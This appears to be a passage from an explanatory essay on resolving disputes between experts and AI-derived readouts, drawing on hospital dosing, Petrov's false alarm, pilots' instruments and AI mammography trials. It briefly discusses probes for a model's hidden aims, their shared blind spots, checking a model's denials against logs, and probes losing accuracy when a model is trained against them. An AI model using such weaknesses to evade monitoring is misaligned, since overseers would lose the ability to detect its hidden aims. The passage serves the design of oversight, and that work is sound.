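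A readout built from different labels avoids the mistakes in the pharmacists' labels, but it still reads the same model processing the same notes. Sadhu and colleagues found shared blind spots, and they cite separate work that found them in safety probes because the probes respond to a general sense of risk. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* advises sending a flagged case to a reviewer who has different information, since a second check on the same input adds little.

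A direct experiment is the best option because it measures the disputed fact. When the dispute is over a model's denial, the closest equivalent is to give the model a task where the overseer can compare its claims with logs, though this tests only claims about its actions. Checks on the single reading, such as rewording the answer, take little effort, so the overseer can run them first.

Waiting for the outcome takes no staff time, but the patient bears the risk if the overseer releases the dose to learn whether it was wrong. If she withholds it, she never learns what it would have done. Waiting makes more sense when harm develops slowly and doctors can reverse it, because C₂ is then smaller.

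Whether to test also depends on the test's drawbacks. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two limits on the probability of disease. Doctors should neither test nor treat below the lower limit, and should treat without testing above the upper one. If the blood test in the table is a fifth as bad as a needless delay, the limits are 2.7% and 42%. All three estimates for the disputed dose fall between them, so the test is justified even at 6%, where the overseer would otherwise have released the dose. An approved dose with no flag has a 2.1% chance of being wrong, which is too low to justify the test.

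### Petrov and the five missiles

Sometimes there is no time for another test. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's control centre near Moscow, correctly reported that the alarm was false. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) argue that the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

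Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he distrusted the warning partly because ground radar, which he considered more reliable, hadn't confirmed it. He told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which seemed too good to be true. Forden and colleagues report that he expected a real attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system, and reports that it had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

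These reasons aren't equally good. The satellites were supposed to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars at most 15, so the radars would have shown nothing at first even in a real attack. The argument about five missiles was stronger because it didn't depend on any of the equipment. Petrov was also right not to treat five alerts as five pieces of evidence, since they all came from one satellite and sunlight on different clouds could set off all of them.

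He put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, so his decision makes sense only if wrongly reporting an attack was at least as bad as wrongly dismissing one. That is plausible, because the radars would have exposed a mistaken dismissal within minutes, but nobody could have recalled a retaliatory strike. The stakes may have been lower than they seem in the story, though. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that the Soviet leadership would have waited for the radars in any case.

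*False alarm, nuclear danger* also describes an American false alarm in 1979. Officials resolved it by checking a separate set of satellites, which showed no launches. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using an additional satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight couldn't cause false readings from both angles at once.

### Why pilots trust their instruments

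Pilots flying in cloud learn the opposite habit. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells them in its instrument flying handbook to trust their instruments and disregard their senses. The inner ear detects only changes in rotation. Duran explains in *Spatial Disorientation* that a pilot can't feel a turn that begins at less than about 2 degrees a second, and that even a stronger sensation can become false after 10 to 20 seconds. A pilot can therefore feel level in a steepening turn.

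Trainee pilots learn this from exercises in which they can check what they felt. A trainee closes her eyes while an instructor slowly puts the aircraft into a steep turn. She feels the aircraft climbing, then opens her eyes and sees that it is turning. According to the handbook, these exercises show that judgments based on bodily sensation are often false.

But instruments fail too. The AOPA Air Safety Foundation's *Spatial Disorientation* counts at least 202 accidents between 1994 and 2003 in which pilots lost their sense of position, 184 of them fatal. Investigators found signs of instrument or vacuum failure in at least 24 of the accidents that happened during instrument flight in cloud. In many small aircraft, a single vacuum pump drives both the attitude and heading instruments, so they can fail together. They also fail slowly, which makes the fault hard to notice.

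The FAA's *AC 91-75* (2003) explains that the first sign of an instrument failure is usually a disagreement with the rate-of-turn indicator, which typically has its own power source. The pilot must then check other instruments to find out which one has failed. The FAA (2022) also tells pilots to test their instruments before every flight.

So pilots let an instrument override their senses, but not their other instruments. They can adopt this rule in advance because everyone knows why the senses fail in cloud, and the instruments have a long record there. An auditor judging whether a denial sounds sincere is much like a pilot in cloud, because her impression carries little information. But her probe's record on undisclosed aims is closer to that of Petrov's satellite system, which had been in service for about a year, than to that of an attitude indicator.

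### Comparing working arrangements in a trial

An institution that handles thousands of cases can also test which way of working gives better results overall, without settling who was right in each dispute. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report such a trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

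| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Nobody had to decide whether the AI or the radiologist was right about any particular mammogram. Random assignment made the two groups alike apart from chance, so a difference in later outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the arrangement. The rise in sensitivity was that large, but the fall in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, since the ratio of 0.88 has a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That result was still enough for the trial's main purpose, which was to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI.

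The result applies to this arrangement, not to AI in general. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, used in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had been concerned. This keeps the radiologists' judgments separate from the AI's but takes more of their time.

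A hospital could randomly assign dosing questions to the pharmacist alone or to the pharmacist with a hold on flagged doses. By the hospital's own figures, 30 wrong doses in 1,000 would reach patients with the pharmacist alone, compared with 18 if holds were added and every hold caught the error. The hospital would need about 2,550 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and would have to check outcomes the same way in both groups.

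When the disagreement is about a model's hidden aims, overseers have no later outcome to count. Researchers could randomly assign teams of auditors to work with or without a probe on models that have a planted secret, but the results would apply only to planted secrets.

### A record of disagreements

Each dispute can improve later decisions if somebody records it properly. For every disagreement, the hospital should keep:

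- the exact claim in dispute
- the versions of the AI system and the probe, with the raw score as well as the flag
- the pharmacist's verdict, his reasons, and whether he had seen the flag
- what the overseer did and how long it took
- the eventual answer, and how anyone established it.

She should write down everything except the last item before anyone knows the answer, because people reconstruct their reasons afterwards. The hospital needs a random sample of cases where the probe and the pharmacist agreed to find the errors they share. A readout may also stop tracking its target if developers train a model against it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls robustness under such training an open question, so the record should note any use of the probe's scores in training.

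Breast screening shows why the eventual answer matters. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish mammograms. The AI flagged 1,166 of the cancers that screening had found, and the radiologists flagged 1,252. A record that stopped there would favour the radiologists, because it would include only cancers that radiologists had caught. The AI had also flagged 126 of the cancers that emerged later, and the radiologists had flagged 39. The totals are almost identical because the researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, but the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers.

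Such records can also supply the likelihood ratio that an overseer needs. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI had given its highest score at the earlier screening to 122 of 305 cancers that emerged between screenings (40%), and to about 9% of the examinations of women without cancer. So among women whose screening had found no cancer, a top score was roughly 4.4 times as likely for those whose cancer emerged before the next screening as for those without cancer.

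An expert's recorded reasons can be as useful as the scores. Suppose that in 16 of the hospital's 56 disputes, the pharmacist cited a fact missing from the notes the AI system had read, such as new dialysis. Only 1 of those 16 doses was wrong (6%), compared with 11 of the other 40 (28%). The overseer could then release a flagged dose when he cites such a fact and hold it otherwise. This rule would have reduced the total loss from the 56 disputes from 44 to 39. With only 16 cases, though, the true error rate when he cites such a fact could be as high as 28%, so she should collect more cases before relying on the rule.

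Staff will keep an honest record only if it isn't used mainly to blame them. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him a few days after the false alarm for mistakes in the logbook. Forden and colleagues report that he thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat for equipment that had gone into service too soon. Aviation has tried to avoid this problem with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots report their own mistakes and near misses. AOPA, the US pilots' association, uses those reports to show other pilots how small disruptions can lead to disorientation.
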